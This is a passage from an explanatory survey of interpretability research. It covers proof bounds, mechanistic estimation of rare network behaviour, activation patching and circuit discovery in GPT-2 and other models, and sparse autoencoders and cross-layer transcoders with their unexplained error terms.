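Much of the gap comes from what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small leftovers in the weights that follow no pattern anyone can describe. Suppose each output of a layer adds up 100 inputs, with weights of +0.1 or −0.1 in no particular order, and the explanation is off by 0.01 on every input. The errors mostly cancel, so each output is typically off by about 0.01. But a proof has to cover the worst case, where the errors all add up and the output is off by 0.1. After a second such layer the worst case is 1, and after a third it is 10, while the typical error is still about 0.01.

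The same thing happened in the max-of-four networks. The matrix that determines attention is the product of several smaller ones, and a simple approximation of the whole product is accurate. When the researchers approximated each factor separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound grew by orders of magnitude, which made the guarantee useless. Multiplying the matrices out avoids this but makes the proof longer. The researchers suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors cancel. If so, fully understanding the mechanisms a deep network uses to do its task would still not give a short proof about it.

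One proposal is to ask for a typical-case estimate instead of a worst-case guarantee. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) had already begun to do this for networks that find the largest of several numbers, estimating the average probability they give to the right answer.

### Estimates that compete with sampling

*Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post from the Alignment Research Center, makes such estimates the goal of a research programme. The Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights and an explanation of their structure. It judges this method against sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and taking the average. Its "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, no longer than the network itself up to a constant factor, that lets an algorithm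 do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation.

The estimate has to be "mechanistic", a word the researchers admit they can't define formally. Roughly, the algorithm may never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a crude analysis of a network predicts an average output of 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic algorithm would use 1 for those 100 inputs and 0 for every other input until it had a reason, based on the network's structure, to do otherwise.

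This makes sense for a model that behaves well whenever somebody tests it. The Center's eventual aim is to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour too rare to turn up in any test. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total.

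The explanation need not be readable by people. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center expect it to be as large as the network and perhaps as incomprehensible, and to be used only by an algorithm. This changes the goal, because an algorithm could use the explanation to estimate a failure rate without anyone learning which parts of the network solve which subproblems.

### Ten weights, 32 weights, 432 weights

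The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of tiny trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 weights, on which others can test their methods. The best-studied ones read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of these networks has two neurons and ten weights. It reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller. The researchers built an idealised version by hand. After it reads both numbers, one neuron holds max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁) and the other holds max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂). If the numbers are 3 and 1, the neurons hold 0 and 2, and the output layer picks the second position. The trained network is almost the same, but two pairs of quantities that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000. The researchers used that mismatch to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured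 rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

They also use a rule called surprise accounting to decide when an explanation is finished. Every check in the explanation that could have come out differently adds bits to a total. Checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them adds 14 bits, four comparisons add 4, and the two near-equalities add about 22, for a total of 40. Any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy is added too, but here there is almost none. An explanation is complete when the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights, and 40 is a plausible figure for that. The rule excludes explanations that merely check case after case, because in a deep network the number of cases soon exceeds the number of bits in the weights.

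The next network reads three numbers, has 32 weights and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers' estimate of its accuracy is roughly as efficient as sampling, and they think they more or less understand it. The network after that reads ten numbers, has 16 neurons and 432 weights, and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what five of its neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent input, and others track similar maximums that leave out a different input. This inspired a handmade network that is right 99% of the time, but most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections and match nothing in the handmade one. The researchers would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the trained network's accuracy as well as sampling does.

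The 432-weight network is harder to explain than the modular-addition network, which has 227,000 weights, partly because the standard of proof is different. Nobody has applied surprise accounting to the modular-addition explanation. The task probably also matters. Modular addition has so much symmetry that one kind of formula covers hundreds of neurons, whereas each neuron in the 432-weight network may need its own explanation.

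### Networks that have learned nothing yet

The programme's clearest success is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies MLPs with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Suppose a neuron adds two such inputs, with weights 0.6 and 0.8, and outputs zero if the total is negative. The total follows a standard bell curve because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so a textbook formula gives the neuron's average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging a hundred random runs would typically miss that figure by about 0.06.

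Later layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow a bell curve exactly. The algorithm carries statistics from layer to layer: averages, correlations between pairs of neurons, and higher-order measures of how far the activations depart from a bell curve. For a network of width *n* and fixed depth, the researchers proved that a version of it needs about *n* times less computation than sampling if the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ordinary ones. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They also gave useful probability estimates for events a hundred times too rare for sampling to measure with a similar amount of computation.

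The advantage shrinks with depth. At eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The code is also often slower, even when it does less arithmetic. More importantly, a random network has no learned algorithm to explain. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Training starts from random weights, so the remaining step is to update the explanation each time training changes them. That step is harder because training can make some high-order statistic important, and the algorithm would have to identify which one to track.

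The Center's results so far cover these cases:

| System | Trained? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of random half-spaces, and related problems | No | Competes with sampling (2025) |
| Wide random MLPs | No | Beats sampling at modest depth (2026) |
| Two-layer MLP with a very wide hidden layer | Second layer only | Partial solution (2025) |
| Second-largest, 10 weights | Yes | Fully explained |
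| Second-largest, 32 weights | Yes | Roughly matches sampling |
| Second-largest, 432 weights | Yes | No competitive estimate |

*Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, also gives some evidence from tests on small trained language models, which were transformers with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling did, but the best methods that treated the models as black boxes did better still. The Center has since opened a public contest to improve its estimates for random MLPs.

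According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the Center's researchers don't have one non-trivial problem in which they fully understand how to identify a network's structure and feed it to an estimator. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, the Center's executive director, separates two assumptions the programme is betting on. He thinks it very likely that every computational regularity has an explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour itself was. He gives the programme about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

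Complete accounts are therefore possible in principle, but so far only for very small networks. The largest explained by the Center's standard has 10 weights, or probably 32. If good results under ablation are enough, the largest has a few hundred thousand. People already knew how to add on a clock and find the largest number in a list, so they could recognise these methods in the weights. They also know how to find the second largest of ten numbers, but that hasn't been enough to explain a network of 432 weights that does it.

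## Removing parts to find the circuit for a task

For a network the size of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million weights, researchers usually try to explain how it does one task rather than explain the whole model. They remove or overwrite parts of the model to see which ones the task needs, and those parts make up the task's circuit. If the circuits for different tasks were separate from one another, finding enough of them might add up to an account of the whole model.

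### Overwriting activations

The basic technique is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The experiment goes like this:

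1. Run the model on the sentence and record the logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" before the scores become probabilities. Suppose it is 3.5.
2. Run the model on a corrupted sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". Save the output of every component.
3. Run the first sentence again, but overwrite one attention head's output with the saved one. The later layers compute as usual from there.
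4. Record the logit difference again. If it is now 2, the head was carrying information worth 1.5.

This takes one extra run per component. GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLP blocks, but about 32,500 connections between them. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) counts 386,713 connections in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. Testing each connection on hundreds of sentences would be slow.

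Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the result would change if an activation changed slightly. The method multiplies that rate by the actual change:

estimated effect = (*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*L*/∂*a*

Here *a* is the activation on the original sentence, *a*′ is the activation on the corrupted one, and *L* is the measure of success. If an activation falls from 2 to 0 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is −1.

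The estimate can be badly wrong when the gradient changes between the two inputs. Suppose *L* equals *a* up to 1 and stays at 1 above that, and *a* falls from 3 to 0. The real effect is −1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. A refinement called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. With points at 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is −1.2. This is much closer, but the method still scores each part separately. Wu and Barez note that the effect of corrupting two connections together need not equal the sum of their separate effects. The OR and AND networks have the same problem.

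### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one GPT-2 small uses for sentences like the one about Mary and John. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates. The model scored the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A person could do the task by listing the names (Mary, John, John), crossing out any that appears twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model does something similar with 26 of its 144 attention heads.

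They worked backwards from the output using path patching, which overwrites a head's output only on its way to one chosen destination. They first found the heads that affect the answer directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. They sorted the 26 heads into seven types:

| Type of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | Records that the word before was "John" |
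| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and passes on its position |
| Induction | Second "John" | Finds "went" using the previous-token heads' record, and also passes on the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | "to" | Reads that position and turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises her score |
| Negative name mover | "to" | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
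| Backup name mover | "to" | Copies a name to the output when the name movers are missing |

If the model finds the answer by looking for a duplicate, it should have trouble when both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the gift. The model then scored the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the model made this error 0.4% of the time.

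To test whether the circuit was faithful, the researchers ran it alone. They replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about who gave what to whom. The circuit reached a logit difference of about 3.1, or 87% of the full model's.

The backup heads came to light when the researchers removed all three name movers to check that they hadn't missed any. They expected the task to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads had taken over the copying. A circuit without those eight would have passed the faithfulness test, so Wang and colleagues added a test of completeness. If a circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from both should do the same damage to both. For a circuit *C*, a model *M* and any set *K* of heads in the circuit, the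 incompleteness score is

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

where *F* is the average logit difference. In an OR network, for example, a circuit with only one of the two routes is faithful. But if *K* is that route, the circuit stops working and the model doesn't, so the score is high.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. The circuit did well when the researchers removed random subsets or one type of head at a time. But when they chose heads one by one to make the score as high as possible, they found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The faithfulness figure is also 87%, by coincidence. Most of these sets mixed several types of head and had no obvious meaning. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the full model when run alone and did about as badly in this search.

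The account also leaves out the MLP blocks, which stayed in place while other parts were removed. Removing any one MLP block except the first did little harm, but removing all the blocks after the first left the model unable to do the task. These later blocks clearly contribute something, but Wang and colleagues left it to later work to find out what.

### When other parts compensate

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar backup behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. On factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", removing an attention layer that contributed to the answer often made a later attention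 layer contribute more.

They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is the amount the layer itself adds to the answer's score, and the ablation effect is the amount the score falls when they remove the layer. For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because later layers also lose an input they might have needed.

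Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was partial and erratic. It could offset almost none of a head's contribution on one token and more than all of it on the next, in which case removing the head improved the prediction.

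Perhaps 30% of the repair comes from the rescaling of the residual stream just before the output. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the right token's score is 15 and the remaining contributions grow by 2%. This adds 0.3, which would shrink a 0.5 drop in the score to about 0.2, even though no other head or MLP block has changed what it does.

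*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that repair always means a backup has switched on. It argues that the opposition is already there in the intact model. Suppose the name movers add 5 to a score, and a counterweight such as the negative name movers subtracts 30% of whatever they add, leaving 3.5. After a name mover worth 2 is removed, the rest add 3 and the counterweight subtracts 0.9, leaving 2.1. The score has fallen by 1.4 instead of 2, but nothing has taken over the missing head's job. A complete account would list a backup as a second mechanism but a counterweight as part of the first, and the size of the repair doesn't show which one caused it.

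Real backups exist, and most searches rank them too low. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing one head at a time ranked the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Scoring the heads again after removing the name movers raised the figure to 94%, but this requires knowing which heads to remove first.

Larger models compensate too. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports the removal of ten heads from GPT-2 XL, which is about twelve times the size of GPT-2 small. The repair amounted to 0.97 in logit difference, of which other heads and MLP blocks supplied 0.51. Compensation also appeared when the researchers stored some heads' weights less precisely instead of deleting those heads, so it can happen even when no parts are missing.

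### How the score depends on the method

The 87% figure for the indirect-object circuit also depends on several experimental choices. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six, including whether to overwrite components or the connections between them, what to replace them with, and whether to do this at every word or only at some. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two made the same choices.

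They then tested the same circuit in other ways. Removing connections instead of whole heads raised the score. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' description had a median well over 100%, meaning the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model did. Other combinations scored below zero on some sentences.

Even the order of the arithmetic can change a circuit's score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Averaging before dividing gives 1.75 out of 2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. The real circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Scores on individual sentences varied even more than in this example, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

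Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone knew how the model worked, because whether a part belongs to the circuit depends on how researchers remove it. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers that a compiler had built from short programs. One outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text. Setting that connection to zero therefore breaks the program, but replacing its value with one from another text changes nothing. Similarly, replacing a part's output in GPT-2 with its average over sentences with other names preserves the information that a name should come next, so the indirect-object circuit doesn't have to include the parts that compute it.

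The usual score becomes even less reliable on ordinary questions. For a multiple-choice question on marketing, Wu and Barez subtracted the average probability of the wrong options from that of the right one. They got −0.04 for the full model, −0.16 for the model on a corrupted question and 0.10 for a small circuit. The usual score for the circuit is therefore more than 200%, although the full model favoured the wrong options on average and the circuit favoured the right one. Their own measure counts any departure from the model's behaviour as an error, and it gives the circuit zero.

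### Parts that every task needs

A circuit can be faithful without being specific to its task, because every task may need the same parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five open models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters with six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, questions about the colours of objects, and easier and harder sets of school science questions.

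For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they used EAP-IG to score every part of the model and kept the top 10%. In Gemma 2 2B, that means 24 of the 234 heads and MLP blocks. A task's circuit consists of the parts that made the cut on at least half of its prompts. They also did all this with individual neurons as the parts. Two of their measures matter most here:

- **Reuse** is the average share of a prompt's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If 21 of a prompt's 24 components do, its reuse is 88%.
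- **The specificity gap** is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is missing, minus the average it loses when another task's circuit is missing. If addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 59 without one of the others, the gap is 1 point.

They repeated the experiment with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with one calculated by modified rules.

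| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Parts per model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Average specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components are consistent from one prompt to the next, but they aren't specific to a task. Removing another task's circuit does about as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their task, but few of the same neurons recur across prompts. Removing the few that do recur lowered accuracy much more than removing an equal number of random neurons, by about half the model's normal accuracy on average. The contrast between components and neurons also held when the researchers replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

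The make-up of the circuits explains much of this. In the two Gemma models, more than 93% of the parts in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 such blocks, so a circuit of 24 parts includes nearly all of them for any task. In one Gemma model, the circuits for Boolean logic and the indirect-object task were identical. This also leaves too few blocks outside the circuit to compare it fairly with random blocks. But the result also holds in the two Llama models, where attention heads made up half or more of the circuits and the gaps were −0.6 and 0.2 points.

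In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads appeared in all six circuits. One of the heads sends most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. Another attends to the digits in a sum and to the names in an indirect-object sentence. Both heads seem to be general-purpose. Li and Subramani didn't work out what the 14 blocks do.

Unlike with the other neuron circuits, removing the one for the indirect-object task left accuracy unchanged. A follow-up in Gemma 2 2B, using features instead of neurons, suggests why. The features that recurred across sentences seemed to represent the template, while the ones that identified the right name differed from sentence to sentence. Otherwise, features had much the same trade-off as neurons.

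The choice of search method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of parts two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. With 24 parts in each circuit, the same-task circuits would share about nine parts and the different-task circuits about 17.

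Li and Subramani suggest that the overlap could be a good sign. Treating the lack of specificity as a failure, as they had done, assumes that tasks ought to have separate circuits. Training may produce operations that serve many purposes, such as looking something up earlier in the text, and a model may handle new situations by reusing them. Earlier researchers had found that two tasks in GPT-2 medium shared 78% of their heads and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. But addition and science questions also share most of their components, and it is hard to see what algorithm they have in common. Some of the shared parts may do work that any text requires, and removing them doesn't show whether they do that or carry out a shared method of reasoning.

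All six tasks have short answers, and none takes several steps. Larger models may also have room for more separate circuits. Even so, these results weaken the case for a complete account. Components recur often enough to describe but do too many jobs for the description to be complete, and an account of the neurons for a task would leave out about 96% of those that matter on a typical prompt.

### One task, several mechanisms

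Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, question whether the examples of a task belong together. They first mixed addition with a second task, in which the model reads which object is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and then names the object in one of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes, where 1 means matching the full model. The circuit for the boxes scored only 0.12 on addition. But a single circuit found from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the one for addition and 55% only in the one for the boxes. The search had combined two mechanisms, which could not be seen from the faithfulness score.

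A circuit found on one version of a task may also fail on another version. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the subject matter, and compared 136 pairs across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in seven neither did. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for naming the first object in a list of boxes scored 0.93 on that question but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Some of the other failures were probably much milder, because they counted any shortfall larger than sampling noise as a failure.

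Their remedy is to group the examples before looking for circuits. A program records which connections matter most for each prompt, sorts prompts with similar records into clusters, and finds a circuit for each cluster. In all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the program mostly put the two variants in different clusters. In four of the seven, the new circuits also divided cleanly between the variants. For the other pairs, the results were not consistently better than with random groups. Someone still has to work out what each cluster means.

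These results and Li and Subramani's can both hold, because Rai and colleagues kept a small set of connections and removed the rest, while Li and Subramani removed whole components. Two tasks can both need an MLP block and send different information in and out of it. This could explain why the circuit for addition fails so badly on the boxes even if every task uses the same components. An engineer who knows only that the model needs the block doesn't know what the block does for each task.

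If grouping were taken to its limit, each prompt would have its own circuit. Wu and Barez looked for such circuits and found that, on average, 1.3% of a model's connections recovered about 60% of its performance on a multiple-choice exam question. In Llama 3.2 1B, that is about 5,000 connections for one answer. In one case, the circuit for a sentence did badly on that sentence while circuits for paraphrases of it did well, so the search is unreliable at this scale. An account made of such circuits would also cover only the prompts that someone had analysed.

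### Removing transistors from a chip

In all these studies, nobody knew the right answer in advance. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried methods from neuroscience on a processor that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I and the Atari video game console. They simulated its 3,510 transistors, removed them one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games.

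Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only one or two games. Some were essential to *Donkey Kong* alone, so an analyst could have reported a set of "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this grossly misleading. The transistors form simple circuits, such as those that add two binary digits, and *Donkey Kong* happened to depend on some of these circuits at start-up, but another game might need them too.

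A complete account of the chip would describe how it fetches an instruction, decodes it, does arithmetic and stores the result. None of these steps corresponds to a game. The experiment found which transistors each game needed, but it did not reveal that the chip had an adder. Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, because they could then have linked the damage to that operation. Researchers who study language models try to isolate simple tasks, but even a sentence about Mary and John requires a model to handle grammar, positions and names at once.

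The results of removing a part are harder to interpret in a language model than in the chip, because engineers designed the chip in neat modules and a trained network may have none. A network also compensates for damage in ways the chip doesn't.

### Why the circuits don't add up

Suppose a team combined the circuits for a thousand tasks into one list. In a model like Gemma 2 2B, the list would soon include nearly every MLP block, so coverage would be high by a simple count of components. But most blocks would have the same entry, "needed for almost everything", with no description of what each of the 9,216 neurons in a block does. A list of neurons would be more informative, but it would omit most of the neurons that matter on a given prompt.

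The sizes of the effects couldn't be added across tasks either. If removing the same 20 components lowers the score on each of six tasks by 60 points, all six tasks depend on those components, but the results don't show how to divide the components among the tasks. The list also wouldn't show how the circuits interact when a prompt calls for two tasks at once, because the experiments test one task at a time.

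There is also no complete list of tasks to work through. Researchers choose tasks that have a one-word answer and an obvious way to corrupt the prompt, and most of what people ask of a language model has neither. A part of the model that behaves the same on the original and corrupted prompts can also be left out of the circuit, and a thousand circuits could all omit it for the same reason.

Removing parts is much better at disproving completeness than at establishing it. To show that something was missing from their circuit, Wang and colleagues needed to find only one set of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model performing differently. If they had found none, they would still have had millions of other sets, and any number of other sentences, left to try. A part whose removal changes nothing may be a backup, or it may do a job that the test didn't require, as many of the chip's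 1,565 "useless" transistors presumably do.

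## Replacing layers with readable features, and what is left over

One method approximates a model's activations as a sum of readable features, then subtracts that sum from the original activations. What remains is the computation that the features don't explain. Its size can be measured exactly on every input, whereas a circuit found by removing parts comes with no record of what it omits.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

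A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activations at one point in a model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the usual form:

*z* = max(0, *W*₁(*x* − *b*) + *c*)  *x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*

Here *x* is the model's activation vector at one token and *x̂* is the copy. The list *z* has one entry per feature and is far longer than *x*. Each column of the matrix *W*₂ is a feature's direction, and *z* gives the amount of each to add. Training sets *W*₁, *W*₂, *b* and *c* to make this loss as small as possible:

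loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second penalizes the use of features, with weight λ, and keeps most entries of *z* at zero.

The sparsity penalty makes some remainder almost inevitable. Suppose an activation consists of three features at right angles, with strengths of 2, 1 and 0.1, and λ is 0.2. Using all three at full strength reproduces the activation exactly, with a penalty of 0.2 × 3.1 = 0.62. Leaving out the faintest adds a squared error of 0.01 but lowers the total loss to 0.61, so training favours leaving it out. Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and kept only the *k* largest entries of *z*, which also loses faint features.

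An SAE shows which features are present, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder imitates a computation instead. It reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output *y*:

loss = ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ

A trained transcoder's features can take the place of the neurons in an MLP block. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that in tests on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and readable as sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

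### A ledger with an unexplained line

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all of a model's MLP blocks at once with a cross-layer transcoder, which has features at every layer. Each feature reads the residual stream at its own layer and can add to the MLP output there and at every later layer. The training loss sums the squared errors in reconstructing the MLP outputs across all layers and adds a sparsity penalty. The penalty for each feature levels off as the feature's activation grows, so the total roughly counts the active features.

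To study one prompt, the Anthropic researchers do the following:

1. Run the original model and save its attention patterns, its rescaling factors and the output of every MLP block.
2. Compute the transcoder's version of each MLP output.
3. Subtract it from the real output at each layer and token, and store the difference in an "error node".
4. Run the replacement with the error nodes added and the saved attention patterns and rescaling factors held fixed.

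The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt. Only addition and multiplication by constants remain between features, so the input to each feature is an exact sum of contributions. An attribution graph shows each contribution as an arrow, with a value equal to the source feature's activation times a fixed weight.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to activate features for saying "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the real model and put in "California" features, the model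 answered "Sacramento".

If the features for saying "Austin" received a total input of 10, the entries might be 5 from "Texas", 3 from "say a capital" and 2 from error nodes. A researcher can trace the first two sources further back, but not the error nodes, because they have no inputs. This is the nearest thing anyone has to a ledger for a language model, because the entries add up to the right total and the unexplained part is marked. However, the graph takes the attention patterns as given, as part of the fixed weights, so it has no entry for how the model computed them.

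### How large the unexplained line is

The largest transcoders for the two models that Ameisen and colleagues studied compare as follows:

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Two further scores measure how much the error nodes matter to the answer. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to the graph's important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that a researcher can trace back to the prompt. If error nodes supply 20% of the input at each step of a two-step chain, the completeness score is 0.80 and the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

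On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which is completed with "telephone", the graph for the 18-layer model scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were lower, at 0.78 and 0.37, probably because the paths had more steps at which errors could enter. These scores come from a single prompt. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

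For Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of that loss is deliberate. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so researchers prune it to make it readable, which also makes it less complete. This happens even with a short prompt. For one that asks for the acronym of an invented security group, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. At the default setting, the graph had 55 nodes and scored 0.70, and with 27 nodes it scored 0.58.

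The unexplained part can also be largest where an explanation matters most. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They point out that the prompt was unlike the text they had trained the transcoder on, but the same is true of many inputs that worry safety researchers.

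Without the error nodes, and with attention running normally, mistakes at one layer disturb the next. Under these conditions, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. This agreement rate depends as much on the prompts as on the replacement. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which made it harder. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% agreement on GPT-2 small. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on a narrow set of prompts about agent memory.

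### What a small rise in loss can hide

Researchers often replace a layer's activations with an SAE's copy of them and measure how much the model's loss rises. To judge the size of that rise, many compare it with the rise from setting the same activations to zero. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the model. By this comparison, the SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance.

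Even a poor copy of the residual stream scores well when the baseline is zeroing it, because zeroing damages the model so badly. Suppose the original loss is 2.00, the loss with zeros is 12.00 and the loss with the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is 2.18. Zeroing adds 10 points of loss and the SAE avoids 9.82 of them, so it scores 98.2%. Yet the model may have needed most of its original training to remove the last 0.18 points.

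Gao and colleagues therefore proposed a measure now called pretraining compute recovered, the share of the original training compute needed to train a model with the same loss as the simplified one. In 2024, when the 16-million-feature SAE replaced the activations at only one layer of GPT-4, the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

A small rise in loss can hide a large drop in ability because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. For each token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A rise of 0.18 could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere, or it could mean no change on 97% of tokens and a rise of 6 on the other 3%, which makes the right token about 400 times less likely in those places. If those were the tokens that required a fact or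 a step of reasoning, the model would still write fluently but would have lost much of what made it useful.

### What the remainder contains

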